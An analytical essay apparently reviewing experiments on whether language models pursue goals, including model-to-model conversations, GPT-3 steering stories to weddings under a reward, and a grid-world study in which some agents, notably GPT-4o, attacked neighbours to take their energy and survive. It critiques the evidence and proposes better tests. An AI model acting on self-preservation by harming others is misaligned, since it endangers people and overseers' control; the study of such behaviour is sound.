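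Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn discussions of controversial subjects. Copies of the same model tended to end up with style and content typical of that model, even without being told which side to take. When two different models talked, they usually ended up closer together, by 23.6% on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least and made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. An agent with a firm aim might resist its partner like this, but so would a process that has no aim and strongly tends to return to the same state.

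The best evidence that the models weren't pursuing spiritual bliss comes from Anthropic's own variation on the experiment. When either copy of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually hadn't reached the spiritual part. If they had been trying to reach it, they would have stayed. If they stopped because they didn't know bliss was coming, then they weren't aiming at it in the other conversations either.

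This also suggests that the experiment's setup produced part of the result. Two polite speakers who have said goodbye but must continue for another 23 turns have little left to exchange except thanks, emojis and silence. Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to stop was accurate.

The early turn to consciousness is harder to explain away, because it happened with and without the exit. A test could require the two copies to sort a long list of addresses before they may talk freely. If they want to discuss consciousness, they should sort quickly and accurately to get to that discussion. If their replies merely tend towards the subject, remarks about consciousness should appear during the sorting and slow it down.

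A model that reaches the same ending by different routes can seem to be pursuing a goal when it isn't. janus told Astral Codex Ten about an OpenAI project that rewarded GPT-3 for cheerful text. The model began to end up at wedding parties whatever the prompt was. Sometimes the story led there naturally, and once the model inserted a section break and opened a new chapter at a wedding. This looks like an agent getting around obstacles to reach its goal, but the reward may only have made weddings likely after almost any sentence.

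### A world where agents can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the prompt again assigns no goal, but the rules favour some behaviours over others. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and finding food gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

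When food was plentiful, agents played by GPT-4o mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. In a separate test of scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. They ran this test with the ordinary prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

A third test did assign the agent a task, fetching treasure from the north. The prompt included a warning that the way led through poison that would soon kill the agent. The last column gives the share of runs in which agents complied anyway.

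| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Shared energy | Complied despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
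| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Without the poison, every model complied every time except GPT-4o mini, which managed half.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, learned from human writing that is full of reasoning about survival. Their evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. These are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six runs of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six runs with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. If the extra sentence made no difference and six of the twelve runs were going to contain an attack anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 8% of the time.

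If the sentence did make a difference, it raises a problem for the idea of an instinct. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the game version because it had been taking the threat seriously in the other version. But the rules and the energy were the same in both, and only the kind of text changed. A model might expect a desperate survivor in one kind of text and a friendly player in the other.

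Much of the survival story comes from the prompt. It states that agents can "attack and kill" others for energy and that they die without it. It also lists each agent's age as "steps survived", names its descendants, asks for its "thoughts and feelings", and leaves a space for a victim's name at every step. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for killing, so the behaviour doesn't depend on that one verb, but they kept the rest of the prompt. An experimenter could describe the same rules as a savings scheme in which accounts close when they reach zero and one saver can take over another's balance. If GPT-4o's attacks depend on how energy functions in the rules, they should continue under the new description.

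An even better test would be to change the rule in the prompt so that any agent that dies returns the next morning with full energy. An agent that wants to stay in the world would then have no reason to kill its neighbour. If it still attacks as often as before, it is acting out a scene about starvation rather than trying to survive.

Avoiding the poison is ambiguous too. Agents that complied got less than half as far north as they did on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, entering the poison helped them neither deliver the treasure nor survive, and even an agent that cared only about the treasure might as well have stayed out. The experiment needs a version in which the agent dies just after delivering the treasure, so that delivering it and surviving require different choices.

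Assistant training could explain some of the differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of six runs, as a helpful assistant might, although sharing doesn't create any food. It is harder to see why the same kind of training would lead GPT-4o to kill.

### The experiment nobody has run

All of these experiments start with an agent, a speaker or a model that has learned to play an assistant. No published study seems to have let a base model continue a plainly non-agentic simulation and counted the agents that appeared. Cao and colleagues let base models keep generating text, but measured how uncertain the models became.

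A weather buoy log would be a good starting text. It gives the time, wave height, wind speed and water temperature every ten minutes, and real logs of this kind rarely contain a speaker. The experimenter could have a base model continue 1,000 such logs for many pages each, sampling tokens from the model's own probabilities. The assistant trained from that model would produce a second set. For each log, the experimenter would record whether a person appears, whether that person wants something, and whether editing what the person wants changes the later readings.

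If no speaker appeared in any of the 1,000 logs, the experimenter could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such logs contain one. If speakers appeared only in the assistant's logs, assistant training would be the most likely cause.

janus's Victorian phone suggests one more condition. Half of the logs could contain an impossible reading, such as a wave 900 metres high. A real log might follow it with an error code or a technician's note, so the experimenter would need real logs with faulty readings for comparison. If the model's logs produced many more speakers after the impossible wave than the real ones did, then mistakes would be one way for an agent to get into a simulation that had none. Models make more mistakes in long texts, so that route would matter most in the long unattended runs that nobody has examined.
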